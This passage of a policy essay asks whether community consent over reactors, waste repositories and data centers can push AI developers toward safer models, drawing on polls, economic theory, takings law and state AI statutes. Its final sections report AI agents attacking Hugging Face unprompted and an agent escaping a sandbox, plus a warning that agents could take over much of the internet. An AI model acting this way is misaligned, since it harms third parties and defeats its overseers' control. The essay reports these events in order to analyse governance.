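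### Japan's consent without a law

Japanese law does not give local governments a veto over restarting a reactor, but power companies seek their consent anyway. *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, from Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, explains that even with the national regulator's approval, a company needs the "understanding" of local communities before it restarts a reactor. The practice rests on political custom and safety agreements between power companies and local governments. Usually only the prefecture and municipality where the plant stands take part.

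The Tokai No. 2 plant, northeast of Tokyo, has a wider agreement. According to The Japan Times (2018), its operator, Japan Atomic Power, agreed in March 2018 to obtain the consent of six municipalities before restarting it, the first agreement of its kind. This gives a say to some towns that don't host the plant. The 2011 Fukushima disaster had shown that an accident could force the evacuation of towns well beyond the host.

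In March 2021 the Mito District Court barred Japan Atomic Power from running the reactor because evacuation plans were inadequate for the more than 900,000 people living within 30 kilometers. The company appealed, but in 2023 it found gaps in the plant's new seawall and stopped work on it. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* reports that the company expected to finish the required work by December 2026. The reactor could not have restarted even if all six municipalities had consented, so their agreement has not really been tested, and nobody knows whether a judge would enforce one town's refusal.

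Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, did get a local decision on restarting. It belongs to TEPCO, which also ran Fukushima, and had been idle since 2012. Two of its reactors had passed the regulator's review, but TEPCO waited for the consent of Hideyo Hanazumi, the governor of Niigata Prefecture. In November 2025 he agreed to a restart on conditions that included new evacuation roads and close monitoring of TEPCO's performance. TEPCO also announced it would contribute about ¥100 billion ($637 million) to the prefecture over ten years, according to Nuclear News' *Japan set to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* (2025).

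The prefectural assembly endorsed the governor's decision in December. Bloomberg's *Japan’s Largest Nuclear Power Plant Gets Formal Restart Approval* (2025) notes that the approval was part of a wider vote on the local budget, which makes it harder to read as a judgment about safety. TEPCO restarted one reactor on January 21, 2026, and suspended it the next morning.

Niigata had earlier used its position to get information that the whole country lacked. The prefecture has had its own committee of technical experts since 2003, and after Fukushima the committee kept asking TEPCO why it had taken two months to admit that the reactors had melted down. In 2016, while preparing its answers, TEPCO acknowledged that its manual had defined a meltdown all along and that it could have announced one within days. TEPCO had a strong reason to answer because it needed Niigata's consent to restart its most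 valuable plant.

Local consent in Japan has had more influence over evacuation than over reactor design. The national regulator reviews the reactor's safety but does not approve evacuation plans, which local governments have to write and carry out. These governments know which roads flood and how many nursing-home residents need a bus. Better roads won't prevent a meltdown, but they could reduce the number of people it harms, a protection that Bento Rodrigues did not have.

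### What the stronger cases had in common

The cases differ on four conditions that affect whether local consent can reach a catastrophic risk:

| Case | Real veto? | Money for independent expertise? | Access to safety data? | Regulator that must answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samarco and Brumadinho | No | No | No: residents did not see the certifiers' doubts | Weak: regulators relied on certifiers that the companies paid |
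| Juukan Gorge | No: the agreement restricted even appeals for help | Some | Partly: the owners learned of the blast too late | No: the state had already given permission |
| Dams under the 2020 standard | No | Companies pay for reviewers, whom they also choose | Better: a public database | Not under the standard itself, which relies on audits and investors |
| Östhammar | Yes, with a narrow national override | Yes, from fees on reactor owners | Mostly, though critics complained of secrecy over the copper experiment | Yes: a court and a regulator both gave written reasons |
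| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | In practice, but not in law | Yes: the prefecture's own committee | Partly: TEPCO answered some questions years late | Yes on the reactor, no on evacuation |

The veto alone did not make Östhammar's council examine the canisters more closely. A university researcher and groups paid by the waste fund raised the objection, and it mattered because a court had to respond to it. Without the veto, though, SKB and the state would have had less reason to spend 25 years informing a municipality of about 22,000 people or to settle who was responsible for the closed repository. A veto makes a community's questions harder to ignore, and money and data help the community ask good ones. A regulator that has to give reasons can then judge the answers, which few councils are equipped to do.

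These are only a few cases, and Sweden and Japan differ from Brazil in much more than the rights of host communities. Östhammar's process produced a public record of the main doubts about the repository and the official response to each, though it hasn't proved that the repository is safe. People near the Brazilian dams never had such a record.

### Does a town that needs the jobs ask fewer questions?

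One objection to using Östhammar as a model is that the town depends on the industry it was judging. Its mayor lists the nuclear power plant and SKB among its largest private employers (Sjöberg 2024, *Östhammar and the repository*), and MKG says SKB supports local sports and culture. In a 2020 poll, 82 percent of respondents favored the repository, according to the UK government's *Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility*.

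SKB's search for a site strengthens the objection. In the early 1990s it wrote to every municipality in Sweden asking for volunteers, and it studied two in the north that had no nuclear industry. Voters in both refused to let it continue. SKB then turned to places that already had nuclear facilities. A company that can choose among communities will tend to end up in one that needs it, so consent from the final site is weak evidence of what an average town would accept.

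Familiarity with nuclear power could also explain Östhammar's support, alongside dependence. People who have lived beside a reactor since 1980 may fear radiation less because they know more about it. SKB's payments were also a weaker inducement than they appear, because Östhammar would have received more if SKB had chosen the other finalist, Oskarshamn. SKB and its owners had agreed with the two municipalities to create 1.5 to 2 billion kronor of added value there, with three-quarters going to the one that did not get the repository.

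The council's record supports a narrower version of the objection. The council needed the jobs but still bargained hard over truck noise and over who would be responsible in the distant future. But on the canisters, where a bad answer could have ended the project, it accepted the regulator's view before the last review was finished. Its members may have trusted the regulator, and their vote doesn't show whether a less dependent council would have waited.

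The Tokai agreement is a partial remedy because it gives a say to cities that would have to evacuate but gain less from the plant than the village that hosts it. Japan's government has since weakened this remedy. In August 2025, it announced that financial assistance for areas around nuclear plants would extend to municipalities within 30 kilometers, up from 10, according to Adnkronos' *Niigata Governor Tolerates Restart of TEPCO N-Power Plant*. Even if the money is fair compensation, it gives more of the towns that might object a reason to want the reactor running.

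Sweden's waste fund avoided part of this problem by separating the money for scrutiny from the benefits of the project. The reactor owners had to pay for the municipal reviewers whether Östhammar voted yes or no. The environmental groups, which did not need the jobs, pressed the question about copper hardest.

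## Whether leverage over data centers reaches the safety of AI models

Sweden's environmental groups wanted to know whether the copper canisters would last, and the approval process let them press the question. A data center's neighbors could ask about AI models at a hearing or in a negotiation, but they probably will only if they object to AI itself and not just to the building.

### What opponents say in their own words

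Most Americans now oppose having a data center near them. In March 2026, Gallup telephoned 1,000 adults and asked about building one in their area "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71 percent were opposed, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. Only 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, 2026) used similar wording in a June survey of more than 3,200 adults and found about 65 percent opposed.

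Opposition has also grown quickly. Heatmap Pro, a research service run by the climate news site Heatmap, has asked registered voters the same question four times. In August 2025, 43 percent were in support and 42 percent were opposed. A year later, 75 percent of 2,045 voters were opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

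These figures don't explain why people are opposed. In April Gallup asked 2,054 members of its web panel to give their reasons in their own words, and then sorted the answers. People could give more than one reason:

| Reason for opposing a local data center | Share of opponents |
| --- | --- |
| Use of resources, such as water and energy | 50% |
| Local quality of life | 22% |
| Cost of living | 20% |
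| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
| Economic effects | 14% |
| Negative views of AI in general | 14% |
| Specific concerns about AI | 13% |

Most of these figures come from The Washington Times (2026). The last comes from Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about the risks of advanced AI but thinks that most complaints about data centers are mistaken. He points out that Gallup did not report how much the two AI categories overlap. The share of opponents who mentioned AI could be anywhere from 14 percent, if everyone with a specific concern also expressed a negative view, to 27 percent, if nobody did both, so at least 73 percent did not mention it.

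Gallup did not count AI safety separately, but the share who mentioned it must be smaller, because these categories would also include anyone who wrote that AI takes jobs or fills the internet with junk. Masley concludes that very few opponents wrote anything close to the concerns of people who work on AI risk. He admits that it would suit him if the opposition were about mistaken beliefs he has spent a year and a half correcting, but the numbers support him on this point.

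Other open-ended answers look similar. In the Virginia survey, opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment", even though the main question mentioned AI. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centers, with 102,328 comments. The arguments against data centers fell into four groups: resource use (43 percent), secrecy and the choice of sites (34 percent), political opposition (13 percent), and political and corporate accountability (8 percent). None was about the safety of models. Reddit users are not typical Americans, but one might expect them to discuss AI more than most people.

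### What changes when a pollster mentions AI

People give AI more weight when a question mentions it. The Virginia researchers listed five possible influences on people's views, including "AI development", and close to 80 percent of supporters and of opponents said they had considered all five. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) describes a Public First poll of 2,007 adults about building more data centers in America. Opposition was 24 percent when the purpose was banking, video and photo storage, and 33 percent when it was training AI models.

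The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports the largest effect, from a June online poll of 1,007 likely voters. If a local data center came with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent wanted to keep it out. If it came with safety guardrails, 38 percent wanted to keep it out and 47 percent would allow it.

The result suggests that residents would welcome a model-safety commitment if someone offered one. It doesn't mean that a developer could win over a fifth of a town by promising to test its models. Almost anything sounds better with guardrails than without them, and the respondents didn't have to give up anything to get them. A better test would have offered the same people a choice between safety rules, a limit on water use and lower electricity bills.

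Pollsters disagree about whether distrust of AI lies behind the local complaints. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) summarizes an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people judge the other three on their own merits but judge data centers by their opinion of the AI industry. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) quotes another report that attributes opposition more to concerns about AI, large technology companies and economic fairness than to living nearby. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, reports that only 8 percent of opponents live near a data center. That figure is limited evidence of distrust of AI, since people who live far from any data center can still worry about what one would do to their water.

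A Harvard survey suggests the opposite. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that YouGov asked 1,000 Americans in November 2025 what a data center would do to power prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life in their area. Expectations about quality of life were nearly three times as important as any other factor in predicting support. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, concluded that people judge data centers much as they judge other large industrial projects. But AI was not one of the five factors, so the survey could not have detected its influence, and most of the rise in opposition came after the survey.

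The best evidence on that rise is from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Opposition to local data centers rose from 49 percent in a survey in February and March to 61 percent in a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. The share expecting AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42 to 39 percent, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68 percent. Heavy AI users were much less worried about AI's effect on the country than people who never used it, but the two groups opposed local data centers about equally.

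Growing fear of AI therefore probably did not cause the increase in opposition, though existing distrust may have made people more willing to believe the worst about a data center. Money might settle many opponents' objections. The Virginia researchers asked 2,642 people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate for every resident would change their answer. The median was $10,000, the same amount NorthPoint has offered each household in Hazle Township. About 22 percent would require more than $1 million. Answers to hypothetical questions about money are unreliable, but these suggest that many opponents would accept a deal that did not change the AI models.

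### Why a company may work on what residents can see

If residents reward quiet fans and low water use but can't observe how well a company tests its models, pressure from residents might even make the models less safe. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) studies this kind of problem in the case of an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher paid according to test scores, for example, may drill pupils for the test and spend less time on curiosity or clear writing. A stronger reward for the measured task can leave the employer worse off, and sometimes a fixed salary works better.

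A simplified version of their model fits an AI developer. The company puts an amount of effort *a* into local problems and *s* into the safety of its models. Residents reward each unit of local effort with *p*, in the form of easier permits. Each unit of safety effort is worth *m* to the company, because of its customers, its regulators or its own staff's convictions. The two efforts together cost

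½a² + ½s² + kas

The number *k*, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. If it is positive, more local work makes safety work more expensive, perhaps because both need the same managers. If it is negative, each makes the other cheaper. The company does best when

s = (m − kp) / (1 − k²)

and the formula for *a* is the same with *p* and *m* swapped. Suppose that *m* is 10 and that growing opposition raises *p* from 10 to 15:

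| How the tasks interact | Local effort | Safety effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They compete (k = 0.5) | rises from 6.7 to 13.3 | falls from 6.7 to 3.3 |
| They are independent (k = 0) | rises from 10 to 15 | stays at 10 |
| They help each other (k = −0.5) | rises from 20 to 26.7 | rises from 20 to 23.3 |

For most of the work, *k* is probably close to zero. Engineers who design cooling systems would not otherwise be testing models for dangerous abilities, and the cost of quieter fans is tiny compared with an AI developer's budget. Data center work and model safety work are more likely to compete for the attention of senior executives and the staff who negotiate with governments.

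Local pressure could also change *m*, the reward for safety itself. If generous water promises persuade the public that a company is responsible in general, the company gains less by proving that its models are safe. It would gain more if residents treated a dangerous model as a reason to reject a data center, and the Virginia experiment suggests that they might. A company that expected to lose several sites after a serious AI incident would have a stronger reason to prevent one, even if no county asked about testing.

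Some measures that address a community's concerns also help make AI models safer. A town may want guards, fences and an emergency plan because it fears an attack on the data center, and the same precautions make it harder to steal the models stored there. A public record of the data center's power use helps residents understand their bills, and might also help outsiders notice a very large training run. A company that has already let an independent auditor into its buildings may find it easier to let one examine its models.

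Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving one person the easily measured tasks and another person the rest, so that strong rewards for the first do not distract the second. The data center industry does something similar when a separate developer, such as Related Digital in Saline Township, builds the site and an AI company uses it. This separation protects safety work from local pressure, but it also means a town's demands may never reach anyone who works on models.

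### What a permit can require

Even a county that wanted safer models would have trouble requiring them as a condition of a building permit. The US Constitution bars governments from taking private property without paying for it, and the Supreme Court has used this rule to limit what officials can demand in exchange for permission to build.

*Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) concerned a couple who wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The commission granted a permit on condition that they let the public walk across their beach, arguing that the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Court rejected the condition because a path along the beach would not restore the view. Such a condition must have an "essential nexus", or close connection, with a legitimate reason for refusing the permit.

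In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), an Oregon shop owner wanted to expand her store, and the city demanded some of her land for flood control and a bicycle path. The Court accepted that these demands had some connection to the project, but ruled that the city also had to show "rough proportionality" between them and the store's effects. *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both requirements, connection and proportionality, to demands for money and to cases where officials refuse a permit because the applicant won't agree to their demands.

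Some lower courts had applied these limits only when officials bargained with a particular applicant. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a California man had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee, set by a general schedule, before he could put a manufactured home on his land. The Court ruled unanimously that conditions set by legislation are not exempt from these limits. It did not decide whether this fee was too high, or how closely a standard fee has to match each project's effects.

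A county can usually require a data center's owner to pay for a larger water main if the building needs one. It would have much more trouble requiring the owner to pay for a national AI safety laboratory, because the laboratory has no connection with the building's effects on the county.

A permit condition that the company test its models before release would not require giving up land or paying a fee, so a court might decide that *Nollan* and *Dolan* do not apply. But the condition would probably still exceed a planning board's authority over land use. It would also affect customers everywhere, because the same model may run in dozens of data centers at once. A requirement for guards and an emergency plan at the site would be much easier to defend, and is probably the closest a permit can come to a model-safety commitment.

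A local government could still adopt a broader rule to draw public attention to the safety of AI models. For example, a ballot question on data centers could also bar companies from using untested AI models in the county. A judge might well strike that part out, but voters would have had a reason to ask what an untested model is.

### Contracts and tax breaks

A company can agree to things that a county could not impose. The developer in Frederick County, for example, agreed to support future state tax legislation. An AI developer could likewise promise to allow outside tests of its models, and to pay a fixed sum if it did not. The county would not need to understand the tests, because it could name an independent body to report whether they took place, much as Pima County's agreement provides for an energy verifier.

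Residents can use their leverage over a data center to obtain commitments on model safety only if the company signing the contract also makes models. They would also have to use their bargaining power on a benefit that goes mostly to people elsewhere.

States have more to offer than counties do, and more people to share the benefit. Georgia estimates that it loses $2.5 billion a year to data center tax breaks, Virginia $1.6 billion and Texas $1 billion, according to Good Jobs First figures reported by NationofChange. Because these tax breaks are optional, a state has more freedom to attach conditions to them than a county has when deciding on a permit. The tax breaks often cover servers, and in some states tenants who buy servers can claim the tax break themselves. A condition on it could therefore apply to an AI developer that rents its building.

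Pennsylvania has the outline of such a system. Governor Josh Shapiro's GRID Standards set terms that data center developers must meet to receive tax incentives, faster permits and other state help. The state House voted 134–68 in June 2026 to write them into law. When the state Senate did not act, Shapiro said he would consider adopting them by executive action, Depp reports. The legislature could add independent model testing to terms like these and require a company that failed to comply to repay its tax break.

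States have mostly used their leverage over data centers for purposes other than model safety. When Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker paused tax breaks for data centers, he asked the legislature for rules on water, energy and nondisclosure agreements, according to Heatmap. An Oklahoma bill would halt construction until November 2029 while the state studied water supply, electricity rates, property values and where data centers should go. Other states still offer tax breaks without any conditions about models. A law that applies directly to AI developers may be a simpler way for a state to seek safer models, and it would not depend on where they build.

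### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

One proposal would make AI safety an explicit condition of building data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored a House version. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes the aim as pausing AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity".

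The bill would stop companies from building new AI data centers or upgrading existing ones anywhere in the United States. It covers any facility used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any data center above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or with racks designed to draw at least 20 kilowatts each, whatever the owner uses it for. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that achieved all of the following:

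- **Approval of AI products.** The federal government must review and approve them before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten "the future of humanity", among other things.
- **Protection for workers.** Policies must prevent AI from displacing people's jobs and share the wealth it creates.
- **Limits on later data centers.** They could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and the communities they affect would have the power to reject them.

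One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers or large-scale AI training to countries without comparable laws. According to the bill's findings, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said they would support slowing down if others did too. The export ban would put pressure on other countries, but it could not stop them from using chips they already had or made themselves.

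Unlike a permit condition, a national moratorium would stop companies from responding to a community's refusal by moving to the next county or state, and a federal agency, rather than a planning board, would judge the models. It would also give companies a reason to support legislation. At present, a company that dislikes safety rules can lobby against them and keep building. Under a moratorium, it could not build until some law passed, although it would presumably lobby for the weakest version.

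The subsidy ban would remove the other source of leverage, because states could no longer offer tax breaks in exchange for safety conditions. The main requirement is also vague, because the bill does not define an AI product or explain how an agency would decide that one is safe. The value of the approval system would therefore depend entirely on the later law.

The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), said the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. In July, Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) found that it had gained relatively little support in Congress.

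A national halt to new data centers has more support among voters. In a May Heatmap poll of 4,118 registered voters, 66 percent of Democrats, 58 percent of independents and 55 percent of Republicans backed one. Heatmap did not ask respondents to choose a condition for lifting the halt.

On November 17, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, a group of current and incoming House members called for the bill to pass, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It would then need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and the signature of a president who wants more data centers.

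### How much time would a ban buy?

Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* makes the left-wing case for using data center construction as leverage. It argues that a moratorium is the public's only leverage to force democratic control over AI, not "the end goal" itself. The fight over data centers has already brought together conservative farmers, suburban homeowners and teenagers, who would be unlikely to join the same campaign about AI regulation.

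Several writers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI are more doubtful. Masley thinks most opposition only changes where companies build. He estimates that companies train the most advanced models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local refusal that has stopped one. He thinks a shortage of data centers would mainly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while training continued. But that depends on how companies divide their chips between training and serving users. A company with too few could instead delay its next training run to keep serving paying customers.

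Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley doesn't give the calculation. For a rough sense of what the estimate implies, suppose that the world's computing power for AI doubles every year and that progress depends on nothing else. Losing 1 percent of that computing power would then delay progress by about five days, and losing 5 percent would delay it by 27 days. A delay of 5 to 10 hours corresponds to a loss of less than 0.1 percent.

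That figure may be about right for a state where companies planned to build little, but it looks too low for Virginia or Texas. Even so, a ban in one state would do little to slow AI. Even a 27-day delay would give safety researchers and legislators very little extra time, and progress also depends on better algorithms, which the ban would not affect.

However, communities could have leverage over a developer even if delaying its data center barely slowed AI as a whole. If a developer loses a year at a site worth billions of dollars while its rivals keep building, the delay can do that company enormous harm even if the world's AI progress slips by only a few hours. The leverage depends on whether the company can get the same capacity elsewhere in time.

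This appears to be getting harder. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centers until the state had completed an audit, Depp reports. Texas had been one of the most popular locations among developers. Peter Gardett, the head of an energy research firm, told Heatmap that investors take local opposition very seriously, and that several large power projects in the PJM region are on hold until it is clear how many data centers will come.

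Masley argues that AI companies can't be very worried about the opposition, because they spend so little on fighting it. But the Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, has set up a national advertising campaign with at least eight state branches, and in October Amazon promised its host communities $1 billion. These efforts cost little compared with what the companies spend on data centers, so Masley may still be right that they expect to get most of what they want.

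In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Chris Koopman and Kevin Frazier oppose a national halt. They accept that pausing data centers would pause AI, but argue that the delay would not make AI any safer and would only put politicians in charge of rationing computing power. Masley, by contrast, thinks a national moratorium combined with strict export controls might be good policy, and the Sanders bill includes both.

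### Would a halt displace rules for models?

Masley's larger worry is that voters may come to see a ban on data centers as the toughest position on AI, and that a politician who has supported one may feel no need to support rules for models. He also fears that exaggerated claims about water use encourage people to see AI as wasteful and useless, which makes it harder to persuade them that it could become dangerous. So he thinks people concerned about AI risk should not repeat claims they believe are false, even to win allies.

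There is little evidence so far that opposition to data centers has reduced the demand for AI regulation. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition rose by 12 points while the share wanting more regulation stayed the same. In June, as opposition was surging, Heatmap reported that the White House had abruptly dropped its hands-off approach and sought early access to new models. The opposition evidently did not prevent this change, though it may not have caused it either. But four months of polling can't show what legislators will do once they have voted for a moratorium.

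Masley raises another problem that applies even if public support for regulation holds up. Very large campuses are easy to find because of their size and heat, which could help a government monitor the training of advanced models. Monitoring becomes harder if local opposition pushes developers toward other countries or toward many smaller sites, which a town might prefer.

Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* objects from the left that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth it is supposed to stop. A halt to construction could do this by making existing data centers more valuable, since the largest technology companies own many of them. These companies might also tolerate a long moratorium better than their smaller rivals, which would make it less effective at forcing the large companies to accept safety rules.

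Opponents' own priorities are another difficulty. At the November press conference, Representative Jim McGovern spoke of the dangers of AI, but Representative Chellie Pingree concentrated on energy prices, the power grid, pollution and quality of life. Congress can end a moratorium at any time by passing another law, whatever conditions the first one set. The new law could protect electricity customers and give towns a veto over new buildings without requiring approval of AI models. Judging by the reasons people gave Gallup, such a law would give most opponents what they asked for.

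## What has moved AI developers' model-safety commitments so far

AI developers were promising to make their models safe well before many towns began to refuse data centers. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Companies have since kept some of these promises, rewritten others and made new ones. The reasons they give rarely have much to do with where they build data centers.

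### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Each company made the same eight commitments, which included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

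OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, though it had signed about a year later than the others. The average was 53 percent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies also did poorly (34 percent) on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. But every company published information about what its models can do, which also helps to sell them.

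A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

A high score is also weak evidence that a company changed its conduct. The highest average score, 92 percent, was for labeling AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse undetectable.

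Much of this uncertainty comes from the wording. For example, the companies promised to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which would fail the test of being specific. The White House also did not set up a way to monitor the results. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

### Companies retreat from promises to pause

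The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices in general. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The lowest grades were for "existential safety", which concerns the risk that humanity loses control of AI. No company got more than a D+, and six of the nine failed. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, and several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so other experts might have graded more generously. But Wang and colleagues ranked the developers similarly, with the same three at the top.

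The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors do. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts".

Anthropic had made one of the clearest promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. Someone who helped develop the idea of such policies explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to create urgency inside the company. If a company has said publicly that it can't safely train its next model without better security, its staff have a deadline for improving security.

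A deadline works only if the company would stop after missing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, put more weight on industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals, and Risk Reports, some of which outsiders review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. By July the policy was at version 3.4.

The case for the change is that a pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals carried on and built an equally dangerous model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than keeping a promise the company won't follow. It describes the new reports as valuable but still largely reliant on Anthropic's own account, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

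Another problem with conditional promises is that if three companies each promise to pause once the other two have, all three can keep their word without ever pausing. Someone outside the group, such as a government, may have to make them pause at the same time.

Honesty about what a company will do is useful, but the revision also shows how little the earlier promise protected the public. That promise was fairly specific and could have been very costly to keep, yet Anthropic could rewrite it without anyone's permission and faced no penalty beyond criticism.

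### California and New York add penalties

Two state laws now limit this freedom. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold only very large training runs reach.

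Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious risks, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

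Under SB 53, a company that ignores its own safety framework can now face a penalty, which makes the framework enforceable in roughly the way a tariff makes a promise about electricity prices enforceable. But a utility commission sets the rate in a tariff, whereas a developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. If a developer replaces "we will not release a model that fails test X" with "we will consider the results of test X", the state can then enforce only the weaker commitment.

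New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's law. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

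These fines are tiny for companies that spend billions of dollars on a single campus. The laws may do more through publicity, since customers, investors and legislators would learn from an attorney general's lawsuit that a company had broken its word.

The laws seem to have affected what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. But some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can override its safety advisory group. A law that requires a framework but doesn't specify what limits it must contain is likely to lead to gaps like these.

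Neither law depends on where a developer builds its data centers. California can regulate a company that does business there even if its models run in Texas.

### Pressure from Washington, recruits and incidents

The federal government has changed companies' conduct without a comparable law. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess its abilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models because they could carry out cyberattacks. These restrictions were costly because they delayed sales, but they came from officials rather than from the companies' own promises.

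The pressure has since increased. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Three serious bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. A company that expects one to pass has reason to adopt similar measures early, to be ready and to influence the details.

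Companies also compete for staff. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He claims that other companies then become more interested in those practices, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but points out that applicants may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in. Amodei also has an interest in presenting his company as the one others copy.

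Incidents have probably had the clearest effect. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Members of Congress demanded urgent action, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development, this attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The attack did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether the company follows its safety practices and report incidents.

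In September, OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system meant to contain it. As with the dams in Brazil, a visible failure prompted action that years of warnings had not. OpenAI's failure did much less harm, which is a reason for companies to publish such incidents before a worse one happens.

### Three announcements in November

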